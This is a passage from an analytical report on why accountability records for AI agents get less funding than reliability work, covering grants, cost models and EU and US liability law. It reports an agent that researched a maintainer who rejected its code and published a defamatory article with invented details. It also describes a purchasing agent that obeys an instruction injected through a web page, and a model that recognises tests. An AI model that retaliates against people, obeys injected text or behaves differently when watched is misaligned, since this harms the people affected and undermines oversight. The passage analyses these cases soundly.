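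The programme's centrepiece is a shared testing ground called the Arena, where agents from different teams will compete for prizes from an initial pool of £8 million. ARIA plans to score agents on whether they complete their tasks and obey security rules, such as not leaking data. Secondary scores may cover cost and performance across different challenges. None of these scores measures the quality of the records agents leave. Contestants will therefore have a direct financial reason to improve their agents' behaviour, but will have one to improve the records only if that helps them win.

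The joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is unusual because reviewers will consider whether a clear "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This shows that several large funders, including one of the leading AI developers, expect such gaps. It is weak evidence that accountability tooling in particular is underbuilt, because the criterion applies to all four research areas and every applicant has to argue that they meet it.

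The call's work on infrastructure is also narrower than its title suggests. Google DeepMind describes it as "stress-testing" protocols for identity, reputation and commitment. A researcher could find and publish a flaw in such a protocol during a one- or two-year grant, but running a registry of agents for the following decade would be a different kind of project. The whole call is worth about a quarter of what Keycard, the agent identity startup, raised in one funding round.

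Some people are trying to build the missing records with much less money. Manifund, a site where small projects seek donations, lists one project for proving which named person approved an agent's irreversible action, and another that includes audit trails for coding agents. These listings show that someone wants to do the work, but the projects may never be funded.

### What a researcher can finish

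Academics need publications, and reliability work can produce them quickly. Someone with a new training method or safeguard can run it on a shared benchmark, compare the score with earlier ones and have a result in weeks. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, could measure reliability without asking any company for its customers' records. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers keep producing benchmarks that others then game or exhaust, and that scores still match real-world behaviour poorly. Reviewers can still use scores from a flawed benchmark to compare methods.

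A system for tracing an agent's action from one company to another is much harder to study. Researchers need the deployer, the developer and perhaps a tool vendor to keep matching records, and they need real incidents to test the system on. Companies have little reason to share logs of their own failures. According to work that Bengio and colleagues cite, commercial secrecy can hinder even joint tests of how different companies' agents interact.

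The auditors in Ojewale and colleagues' survey had already run into these obstacles. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant. A journalist described building a custom program almost every time they collected data from a website, then doing a "huge amount" of work to keep the programs running. Outsiders who collected data without a company's permission also risked losing access. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

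Grants rarely last long enough to cover the upkeep. ARIA's first tooling projects run for three months to a year. In the joint call, Schmidt Sciences funds longer projects through successive one-year gifts, and later gifts depend on progress. It lets teams spend the money on software engineers and cloud computing, so a team could build a shared log with a grant but would need other income to keep it running.

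Even a well-funded shared facility takes time to build. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA* offers up to £10 million over up to three years to design and build the Arena. In February, ARIA planned to have the Arena running by the end of 2026, but the opening has since moved to early 2027.

This evidence makes it plausible that academic incentives favour reliability, but it is indirect, because it shows what each kind of work requires of a researcher and not how researchers choose their topics. Published papers suggest that the incentives haven't kept researchers away from accountability tooling. At least a dozen papers from 2026 propose or test ways to authorise, record or trace agents' actions, including *Auditable Agents*, *Right to History* and *Audita*. That count doesn't show whether the field is catching up, because papers on reliability may have multiplied just as fast.

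Incentives may have more influence on what kind of accountability research gets done. Most of these papers describe a prototype that a small team could build and test alone, such as Zhang's PunkGo. Du and Chen could also compare Audita with other methods on Who&When, because somebody had already collected and labelled its failures. A similar public collection of failures that crossed company boundaries would probably attract researchers too, but somebody would first have to persuade the companies to contribute.

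### Harder problems, or work that papers don't count

Reliability may also get more research because it needs more. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* compares the development of frontier AI to alchemy because nobody has a scientific understanding of what makes these systems trustworthy. Evaluation has also become unreliable. Bengio and colleagues describe tests by Apollo Research in which a Claude model often said it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the results could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer either, so reading that reasoning may not reveal a problem.

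Engineers already understand how tamper-evident logs work and where they fail. If model reliability has the deeper unsolved problems, a research funder could sensibly give it most of the money and leave logs and credentials to engineers.

Much of that engineering takes place where a count of papers would miss it. Bengio and colleagues mention several examples from the past two years:

- The US standards agency NIST has started an initiative on standards for AI agents.
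- A Chinese national committee is writing standards for agents' identity codes and for managing their identities.
- Alibaba, Cisco and Okta have worked together on a framework for authorising what agents do, including when one agent delegates to another.
- OpenTelemetry, a project for monitoring software, is defining common labels for agents' actions, so that tools from different vendors can describe the same event in the same way.

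Those common labels would probably help an investigator more than another prototype would. But an academic who spent two years agreeing on field names would have little to show a hiring committee. A good deal of useful work could therefore produce few papers, and the two pages on agent infrastructure in the Singapore Consensus may understate how much is being done.

This reply explains some of the gap but doesn't settle whether the balance is right. Accountability also has hard research problems, such as dividing blame among several causes. And a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it should get additional money. A set of common log fields could be worth far more than it costs even if designing it required no new science, and another million dollars might make no difference to a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

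Even if accountability tooling is an engineering problem, someone has to pay for the work. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent AI incidents, but "market incentives alone were insufficient" to avoid them. They are referring to AI safety in general and don't say how many of those incidents involved missing records. Still, if companies leave known safety methods unused, they may do the same with known record-keeping methods, and more research papers would not change that.

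Research funders are only partly set up to fill this gap. Companies cannot lead projects under the joint call, although they can partner with a university or charity. ARIA funds companies, but it has put off support for production software, integration and pilots until a later call, which it expects to open in mid-2027.

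## Harm to outsiders, and when the imbalance would be efficient

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. An outsider's loss from an agent's failure is one example, and it gives deployers a reason to keep too few records. But omitting records may also be the right choice for everyone, for instance when the agent rarely fails.

### An agent with no known owner

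Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires that any new code involve a human who understands the changes.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts about the case, Shambaugh writes that the agent then went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published an article accusing him of prejudice and fear of competition. It also presented invented details as facts. In the second post, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually from people who had followed a link to its article rather than to his reply.

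Shambaugh could reconstruct some of what had happened from public data. GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, shows each account's activity. In the third post, he uses this record to work out that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the article eight hours in. It seems unlikely that a person steered it the whole time, although someone could have ordered the article. The agent's personality came from a text file that both the operator and the agent could edit, so Shambaugh asked to see the file's history. He had to ask publicly because he didn't know who the operator was.

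The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologised and said they had neither ordered the article nor read it beforehand. They had switched between AI models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh's fourth post quotes the operator's usual reply when the agent reported a comment: "you respond, dont ask me". They left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

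In Weiss's March interview, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh explains that finding the operator would have taken a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to Google, and perhaps more after that. He says there is "no infrastructure here to tie these actions to an identity" of someone responsible.

Days after the agent's article, the news site Ars Technica published quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars Technica withdrew the story and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised. Part of the difference from the agent's case is that, unlike an anonymous hobbyist, a news site has a reputation to protect. But Shambaugh points out that readers could put pressure on Ars Technica because they knew who had published the story.

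Shambaugh might not have received any money even if he had known the operator's name. In his posts he calls the article defamatory, but in the interview he says he doesn't think it was libellous. With the name, he could still have asked the operator to stop the agent and correct the article straight away.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find an operator whose agent uses a model hosted on a company's servers. Someone plants a distinctive marker, or canary, in text the agent will read, and the hosting company searches its records for the marker. Shambaugh could have put one in a GitHub comment. He might have had to ask each of the several providers the operator used, but a single match would have been enough. The method fails if the operator runs an open model at home, or filters and rewrites incoming text to remove markers. It also relies on the hosting company to search its records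 for a stranger's benefit.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that linking agents to humans would solve only a small share of the problems agents will cause, because agents will pursue goals in ways their humans can't predict. It concludes that the law may also need to hold agents themselves accountable. Shambaugh's case suggests that such links could still help a good deal. The operator may not have predicted the article but could have switched the agent off once it appeared, and would have had a stronger reason to if people had known who the operator was.

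This operator bore almost none of the harm, and an operator in that position has no financial reason to invest in either reliability or records. An externality alone could therefore lead to too little investment in both. It favours reliability over records only if the deployer keeps more of the benefit from reliability than from records.

### What a deployer gains from each purchase

Suppose, with invented numbers, that failures of a company's agent cause $500,000 in losses a year. The deployer bears 40% of this, or $200,000, through refunds, lost business and staff time. Outsiders bear the other $300,000.

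The deployer can spend $50,000 on reliability work that halves the number of failures. Its own losses fall by $100,000, so it comes out $50,000 ahead. Or it can spend $50,000 on records, which help it find and limit damage sooner but don't prevent failures. If records cut each loss by 30%, total losses fall by $150,000, for a net gain of $100,000 across everyone affected. The deployer's share of the $150,000 is $60,000, so it comes out $10,000 ahead.

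In a hypothetical case from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026), a company's purchasing agent reads a web page containing an instruction to treat a rival supplier's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If somebody had read a log of its decisions after 10 orders, the company would have avoided three quarters of the overpayment. The rival supplier, an outsider, could also have competed for the other 30 orders.

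Outsiders can also use records to identify whom to claim against and as evidence for the claim. After the 30% cut, outsiders still lose $210,000. If the records let them recover half of that, the deployer pays $105,000. That leaves it $95,000 worse off than it would be without records, so it doesn't buy them.

| Purchase | Remaining losses | Everyone's gain after cost | Deployer's gain after cost |
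| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability work | $250,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Records, if outsiders recover nothing | $350,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Records, if outsiders recover half | $350,000 | $100,000 | −$95,000 |
| Both, if outsiders recover nothing | $175,000 | $225,000 | $30,000 |
| Both, if outsiders recover half | $175,000 | $225,000 | −$22,500 |

Everyone together does best if the deployer buys both reliability work and records, but the deployer does best with reliability work alone. This is true even if outsiders never recover anything, because halving the number of failures also halves what the records can save. In this example, leaving out the records forgoes a fairly small part of the possible combined gain, $25,000 of $225,000.

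Compensation makes the deployer poorer without making society poorer, because it is a transfer. Outsiders receive the $105,000 that the deployer pays. Counting their lower losses as well, they end up $195,000 better off, which together with the deployer's $95,000 loss gives the same overall gain of $100,000. In general, let L be the yearly losses, s the deployer's share of them, d the proportion by which records cut each loss, k the cost of the records, and r the share of their remaining losses that outsiders recover. Then:

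everyone's gain = dL − k

deployer's gain = sdL − k − r(1 − s)(1 − d)L

The recovery rate r affects only the deployer's gain. With these numbers, records would leave the deployer worse off if outsiders recovered more than 4.8% of their remaining losses. Lawyers' fees and time spent on false claims, however, would reduce the overall gain to society.

Compensation also affects how much further reliability work the deployer does. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* says a key goal of accountability is to create incentives to make harm less likely and less severe. A deployer that bears 40% of each loss and must repay half of the rest bears 70% in total. Suppose it already has records and has done one round of reliability work, and a further project would cost $45,000 and prevent $70,000 of the remaining losses. At 40%, the project saves the deployer $28,000, so it declines.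 At 70%, the project saves it $49,000, so it goes ahead, and everyone together gains $25,000. Records can therefore lead to more reliability work, but a deployer won't buy them for that purpose, because it could avoid the extra liability by having no records.

In principle, outsiders could pay the deployer to keep records. Once the deployer has done the reliability work, keeping records would cost it $20,000 more than they would save it, even if no one made a claim, but would reduce outsiders' losses by $45,000. If outsiders paid $30,000, both sides would gain. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that such bargains would solve the problem if bargaining cost nothing. But a stranger who receives a misdirected email can't bargain beforehand, because neither side knows who the recipient will be.

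Deployers also have a reason to let too many actions through without approval. Darapaneni and colleagues model the cost per action of running an agent as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions the agent takes without review, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. If h is less than c, the value of a that minimizes total cost is (c − h) / (2βh), up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at 80% of the review cost, an agent should take 8% of its actions without review. A deployer that bears 40% of the harm would treat h as 32% of the review cost and let the agent take 71% of its actions without review.

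That gap is probably too large, because in the model a reviewer prevents all the harm, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so it can show the direction of the error but not its size.

### When leaving records out is efficient

The same numbers can also justify leaving records out. Reliability work is the better first purchase for everyone, with a gain of $200,000 compared with $100,000 for records. It also halves outsiders' losses, so a deployer that starts with reliability isn't neglecting outsiders.

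Suppose better models then cut the losses to $100,000 a year. Records costing $50,000 would save only $30,000, a net loss of $20,000. Outsiders might still want the records. If the records let them recover half their remaining losses from the deployer, outsiders would gain $39,000 and the deployer would lose $59,000. Fairness may still be a good reason to make the deployer pay for the records, even though they would cost more than they save.

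If the company then uses the agent three times as much, with the same failure rate and record-keeping cost, losses rise to $300,000. Records now save $90,000 in total, which is $40,000 more than they cost. Building them is efficient once losses exceed about $167,000, so leaving them out was efficient at $100,000 but is inefficient at $300,000. The deployer would still leave them out, even if nobody made a claim, because its share of the savings is only $36,000 and the records cost $50,000.

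Whether records are worth building therefore depends on how fast use grows compared with reliability. Gartner's forecast of 136% growth in spending on agents within business software is a rough guide to growth in use. If losses grew at that rate, they would rise from $100,000 to $236,000 in a year, well past the break-even point. If the failure rate also halved that year, losses would reach only $118,000, and leaving records out would still be efficient.

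Darapaneni and colleagues suggest an upper limit on spending from Gordon and Loeb's 2002 work on information security. Under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it is trying to prevent. At losses of $100,000, the limit is $37,000, which rules out the $50,000 records. At the original $500,000, the limit is $184,000, enough for both purchases. But if a deployer counted only its own $200,000 in losses, the limit would be $74,000, enough for just one. A purchase below the limit can still be a waste of money.

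All these calculations assume the company knows its losses. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an organisation that can't reconstruct what its agents did also can't tell what controlling them is worth. Outsiders' losses are especially easy to miss, because an outsider who can't trace an agent has nobody to complain to. If the company measures losses of $100,000 but outsiders have lost another $70,000 that nobody linked to its agent, the records would be worth building after all.

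A company could estimate its losses better by keeping full records for a random tenth of the agent's runs. This would cost less than recording everything, but it wouldn't help someone harmed in one of the other runs.

### Privacy and storage

The example with triple the use overstates the gain from building records, because a busier agent produces a larger log. Suppose the extra entries cost $10,000 a year to store, and the log has a 2% chance each year of leaking and doing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so the gain from building records falls from $40,000 to $10,000. If the chance of a leak is above 3%, building them produces a net loss.

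Most of the harm from a leaked log would fall on the people whose data it contains, so that harm is also an externality. A deployer might keep a full copy of every email because its engineers find the copies useful, yet not record who approved each email. It would then hold too much personal data and still have too little accountability tooling.

Some records carry much less risk. The company could delete each email after a month but keep its hash, the time and the approver's name. If the stranger still had an exact copy, an investigator could check it against the hash. But the investigator couldn't search the deleted emails for similar leaks.

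Evidence from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests that companies respond strongly to the cost of holding data. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that EU firms cut data storage by 26% relative to American firms, consistent with a 22% rise in the effective cost of data. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data account for a small share of them. For most companies, the cost of storage alone is therefore unlikely to justify keeping no records.

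Small companies may be an exception. Frey and Presidente, whom Darapaneni and colleagues also cite, found that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and burdened smaller firms disproportionately. Record-keeping could do the same if much of its cost is fixed. A company with a tenth of the original losses would save $15,000 a year by keeping records, far less than the $50,000 cost.

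### A model of hidden harm

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, study the same problem for a whole economy. They argue that as agents make it cheap to get work done, people's capacity to check that work becomes the main limit. Work that nobody checks can look fine for a long time, like a program that passes all its tests but contains a security flaw. Their formula for this hidden harm is

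X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)A

τ is alignment, or how closely the agents' work matches what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. v is the share of the agents' work that people can afford to verify, and A is the amount of agent labour. With 1,000 hours of labour, alignment of 0.9 and a verified share of 0.6, hidden harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or the equivalent of 40 hours of harmful work.

| Alignment | Hidden harm with 60% verified | Hidden harm with 80% verified | Reduction from verifying more |
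| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 40 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 0.98 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

Raising the share of work that people verify from 60% to 80% prevents 20 hours of harm when alignment is 0.90, but only four when it is 0.98. Raising alignment from 0.90 to 0.98 likewise prevents 32 hours of harm when people verify 60% of the work and 16 when they verify 80%. Each improvement therefore prevents less harm once the other has been made, just as records saved less after the reliability work. Growth in use can cancel this out. With 5,000 hours of labour and alignment of 0.98, the same increase in verification again prevents 20 hours of harm.

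These results follow from the formula, which Catalini and colleagues offer as a definition, not a measurement. It assumes that verified work does no hidden harm and that alignment is the same in verified and unverified work. In the first case above, 100 of the 1,000 hours are misaligned, and the formula counts 40 of those as unverified. If 80 were unverified, because agents tend to go wrong on tasks that are hard to check, the hidden harm would double.

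Verification also isn't the same as accountability tooling, since a check that leaves no record is reliability work. Accountability tooling affects the model by making verification cheaper. Catalini and colleagues count a task as affordable to verify if

wt / S < B

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, S is the checker's experience, and B is the budget for checking. With invented values of 60 for w, 10 for t and 2 for S, checking costs 300, which is too much for a budget of 200. A log that cut t to 6 would bring the cost down to 180. Catalini and colleagues expect tamper-evident logs and signatures to have this kind of effect, but they don't test how much checking time such tools save.

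From these assumptions they derive two results about the imbalance. The first is that deployers verify too little if they bear only part of the harm and if one company's checking also helps others, for example through shared tools and safety knowledge. If the cost of checking rises with the square of the effort, and each extra unit of effort verifies the same amount of work, deployers that bear 40% of the harm make 40% of the optimal effort. The proof is sound, but much of the conclusion is already in the assumption that deployers don't bear the full harm. How much they really bear has to be determined from evidence outside the model.

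In the second result, a company's most profitable verification budget rises with its liability and its use of agents, and falls as alignment improves. This partly supports the efficiency objection, since a company with better-aligned agents can be right to spend less on checking them. Catalini and colleagues describe these parts of the paper as sketches and leave the full treatment to a later version.

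Another part of the model suggests that cutting back on verification could be dangerous in the long run. Catalini and colleagues assume that alignment needs constant upkeep and settles at

τ = T / (T + ηG)

where T is the human effort spent on oversight, G is the gap between what agents can do and what people can verify, and η is how quickly alignment slips. If agents can do every task, the gap is simply the unverified share. With T at 0.5 and η at 1, verifying 90% of the work keeps alignment at 0.83, while verifying half lets it fall to 0.5. The unverified share is then five times as large, but the hidden harm is 15 times as large because alignment has got worse too.

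That warning depends on whether alignment slips in this way, and the paper has no data on it. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke the rules markedly less often, even though agents had become more capable. This counts somewhat against the assumption, but they tested agents on tasks with known rules, and the paper's model mainly concerns failures that are hard to measure.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that having AI check other AI makes alignment slip much faster, because the agent and its checker may share the same blind spots. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment did far better than the human testers, but the experimenters had inserted the dangerous commands, so the test couldn't measure how often the check misses a mistake the agent would make on its own.

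## Records that can be used against their keeper

A log of the misdirected email might show that the company had checked the address and an outside tool later changed it, or that the company had switched off the approval gate to save time. The company has to decide whether to keep a log before knowing which the log will show, so the log's value depends partly on what a court would do without it.

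A missing log matters more when an AI agent sent an email than when an employee did, because a lawyer can question the employee. Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that monitoring and enforcement, two of the usual ways to control someone who acts for you, may not work on agents that make "uninterpretable decisions" at great speed and scale.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the customer whose data leaked sues the company for $10,000, and the company is at fault in 60% of such cases. Assume for now that a log would show whether the company was at fault, and that nothing else could.

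If the customer has to prove fault, a company without a log pays nothing. If missing records count against the company, it pays every time it has no log. If it must pay regardless of fault, having a log doesn't change whether it pays. The table gives the average payment per claim.

| Rule | Payment without a log | Payment with a log | Log's value to the company in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
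| Customer must prove fault | $0 | $6,000 | −$6,000 |
| Missing records count against the company | $10,000 | $6,000 | +$4,000 |
| Company pays regardless of fault | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

If missing records count against the company, instead of the customer having to prove fault, the log's value to the company rises by $10,000, the full amount of the claim. The increase is the same however often the company is at fault. If f is the share of claims in which it was at fault and D is the amount claimed, the log's value rises from −fD to (1 − f)D, an increase of D.

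Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) gives an economic reason to put the burden of proof on whichever side can produce the evidence more cheaply. In the case of the email, that side is the company, because the customer can't see its systems. The drawback is that people with weak or invented claims can sue too, and the company would have to search its logs each time.

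Courts would also need to decide what counts as a missing record, because a company might hand over a log that shows the email going out but has no field for approvals. A convincing forgery would save a company at fault $10,000, so tamper protection becomes more important. If someone deletes a message, Du and Chen's Audita reports a wider range of possible responsibility and never a clean acquittal. A court could then rule against whoever should have kept the message.

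If the company has to pay regardless of fault, it no longer needs the log to defend itself against the customer, but it may want the log to recover money from a supplier. The customer still has to show whose agent sent the email, which is easy when the company's name is on the email. But an anonymous operator like the one in Shambaugh's case would still have a good reason to keep no log.

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) shows how a seller can be forced to reveal what it knows if buyers assume the worst about its silence. But Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people can safely stay silent if their audience can't tell whether they have any information. By the same reasoning, a court can't always make a company disclose its records by assuming the worst, and a company that never made a log is safer than one that made a log and hid it.

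### What careful companies gain

Courts make mistakes, and victims often have other evidence, so the assumption that only a log can settle fault is too strong. Let w be the chance that a court without the log would wrongly blame a careful company, and e the chance that a customer could prove real fault without it. If the customer has to prove fault, the log is worth

(1 − f)wD − f(1 − e)D

to the company. The first term is what it saves when the log clears it, and the second is what it loses when the log convicts it. With w at 0.3 and e at 0.5, a company at fault in 10% of claims gains $2,200 per claim from its log. A company at fault in 60% loses $1,800. The break-even point is 37.5%.

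So careful companies can want logs even when the law puts the whole burden on the victim. Logs also help companies repair faults and reassure customers, and corporate security chiefs already ask for them. Companies that avoid logs for legal reasons will tend to be the careless ones, whose records would be most useful to victims.

### How hospitals and Google behaved

Nobody seems to have measured whether companies avoid logging their AI agents for fear of lawsuits. The closest evidence comes from *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2011), which studied American hospitals from 1994 to 2007. During that period, many states introduced rules that made it easier to use electronic records in court. Hospitals in states with such rules were a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records.

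Hospitals had reason to fear that their electronic records would be used against them in court. In one case, surgery left a patient quadriplegic, and the lawsuit at first focused on the surgeon. Then a timestamp in the electronic records cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been present throughout, and the patient's lawyers turned to the anaesthetist. Timestamps can also mislead. When a radiologist in Arizona opened a patient's record to prepare for questioning under oath, the system marked the record as modified just before the questioning.

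Fear of damaging evidence explains only part of the effect. Industry specialists told Miller and Tucker that computer and forensic experts added about 50% to the cost of assembling a defence team, and the rules deterred small hospitals most, which suggests that fixed costs mattered. But the effect was stronger in states with more malpractice suits of the kind that electronic records could support. Fear of damaging evidence explains that pattern better than cost does, although more suits would also mean more requests for records.

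Electronic records may have harmed hospitals less than the hospitals expected. Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan (2020), in *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes*, examined 7,411 malpractice claims against 161 Florida hospitals. Claims ended about four months (12%) sooner if the hospital used electronic records at the time of the alleged malpractice. The gain seemed to come mainly from claims that patients dropped or that never became lawsuits. Perhaps some patients saw early from the records that they had no case, but the study did not measure who won.

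Miller and Tucker also cite a survey of Massachusetts doctors, in which 6.1% of those with electronic records had a history of paid claims, compared with 10.8% of those without. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for factors such as speciality and practice size. So there is decent evidence that legal exposure discouraged hospitals from keeping electronic records, but much weaker evidence that the records helped or hurt them in court. In Cision's *Malpractice litigation's effect on electronic medical records (EMR) adoption*, Tucker argues that searching data for a "smoking gun" is much easier than searching for a "golden defense", and that clearer rules about which data courts will accept would reduce hospitals' uncertainty.

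The one-third figure shouldn't be applied to agents. The hospitals were deciding whether to buy an expensive computer system, whereas a company that uses an agent usually gets some kind of log with it and decides only what to record and how long to keep it. Leaving out the approver's name or deleting logs early is an easier way to avoid leaving evidence, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

Google did something similar with its employees' chats, which disappeared after 24 hours by default. In the 2024 antitrust ruling on Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta was "taken aback" by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Mehta imposed no penalty for the lost chats because they would not have changed the result. In Epic Games's separate case against Google, Judge James Donato told the jury it could assume that the deleted chats would have hurt the company.

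### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, which weakens any rule that works by making it pay. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small company has $200,000 in assets and an agent that could leak enough data to do $2 million of harm. An approval gate that keeps good records would cost $9,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. It would prevent $80,000 of expected harm a year, so the company should buy it.

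If the company pays regardless of fault, the gate reduces the chance of losing its $200,000 by four percentage points. That reduction is worth $8,000, so the company doesn't buy the gate. If the company is liable only when careless, the gate removes the whole 5% risk, which is worth $10,000, so the company buys it. Shavell similarly finds, as a general result, that companies with few assets take too little care when they pay regardless of fault, and that a fault rule can lead them to take more care.

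This advantage depends on evidence. If the customer has to prove fault and there is no log to prove it with, the company pays nothing whether or not it buys the gate, so it doesn't buy it. The company buys the gate if it can escape liability only by showing a record of its care. Counting missing records against companies with limited assets may therefore work better than making them pay regardless of fault. But if this company had less than $180,000 in assets, none of the three rules would persuade it to spend the $9,000. A larger company could also put a risky agent in a subsidiary that owns very little. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy.

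### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed this obligation, which Du and Chen describe as already in force. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

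The delay did not change what the logging duties require. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 19 places a similar duty on providers. OpenAI's compliance platform keeps logs for 30 days, so someone would have to store a copy of a high-risk agent's logs for another five months.

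An agent that only writes to customers about their orders would normally not be high-risk, but a general office agent might be, because of how its developer sells it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. The draft would also treat several linked agents as one system when each one's output influences decisions, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the final version may differ.

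The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that manufacturers can also be liable for bad updates and missing security updates while they control the software.

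The Directive gives manufacturers a reason to produce their records. If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The same presumption can apply if the product lacks logging that the law requires. And if a case is so technically complex that the victim faces excessive difficulty in proving it, the court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one was likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

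Disclosure covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. If a developer never recorded approvals for an agent outside the high-risk category, it has no approval record to disclose and has broken no logging duty. The victim would have to rely on the allowance for complex cases. The deployer may hold a better log, but a company that merely uses an agent isn't its manufacturer, so whether the victim could get that log would depend on national law.

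The Directive also leaves out many of the harms that office agents cause. It doesn't cover financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination when they occur on their own. JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), and the Directive won't change that.

| What the agent does | Duty to log under the AI Act | No-fault claim under the Directive |
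| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends private data to the wrong person | Usually none | No |
| Overpays a supplier | Usually none | No |
| Deletes a family's photos | Usually none | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Unfairly rejects a job applicant | From December 2027 | No |
| Injures a patient through a certified medical device | From August 2028 | Yes, if a defect caused it |

The AI Act and the Directive therefore overlap mainly where agents can cause physical harm. Delays in passing national laws may open further gaps, because people generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

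For the email, the GDPR matters more. It entitles people to compensation for harm caused by unlawful handling of their data, unless the company proves that it was not responsible. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its security measures were appropriate. An organisation with poor records will struggle to do that, so for personal data the EU already has something close to a rule that counts missing records against the company. But the victim still has to prove the damage. In a 2024 case about a German electronics shop whose staff had handed a customer's paperwork to the wrong person, the court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough for compensation.

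The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents involving agents. Lawmakers remain split, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What American law requires

In the United States, a victim who sues for negligence generally has to prove fault. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law removes one defence, but it doesn't require anybody to keep a log.

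A company in federal court has to preserve relevant electronic data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it fails to take reasonable steps and the lost data can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to offset the damage to the other side's case. But the judge can tell the jury to assume that the data was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

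Companies therefore face little risk under this rule for data they never recorded, or deleted routinely before a dispute was foreseeable. Some state rules are similar. Miller and Tucker list Montana and New Jersey among the states that by 2007 had excused data lost through the "routine, good faith operation" of a computer system.

The logs a company keeps can reach people it never meant to see them. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A company that sees this may well decide to record less, since the duty to preserve records applies only to records that exist.

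The law does require record-keeping for some uses. California employers, for instance, must keep data from automated employment decisions for four years. That would help a rejected job applicant but not the customer in the email case.

### Logs that meet the duty but answer nothing

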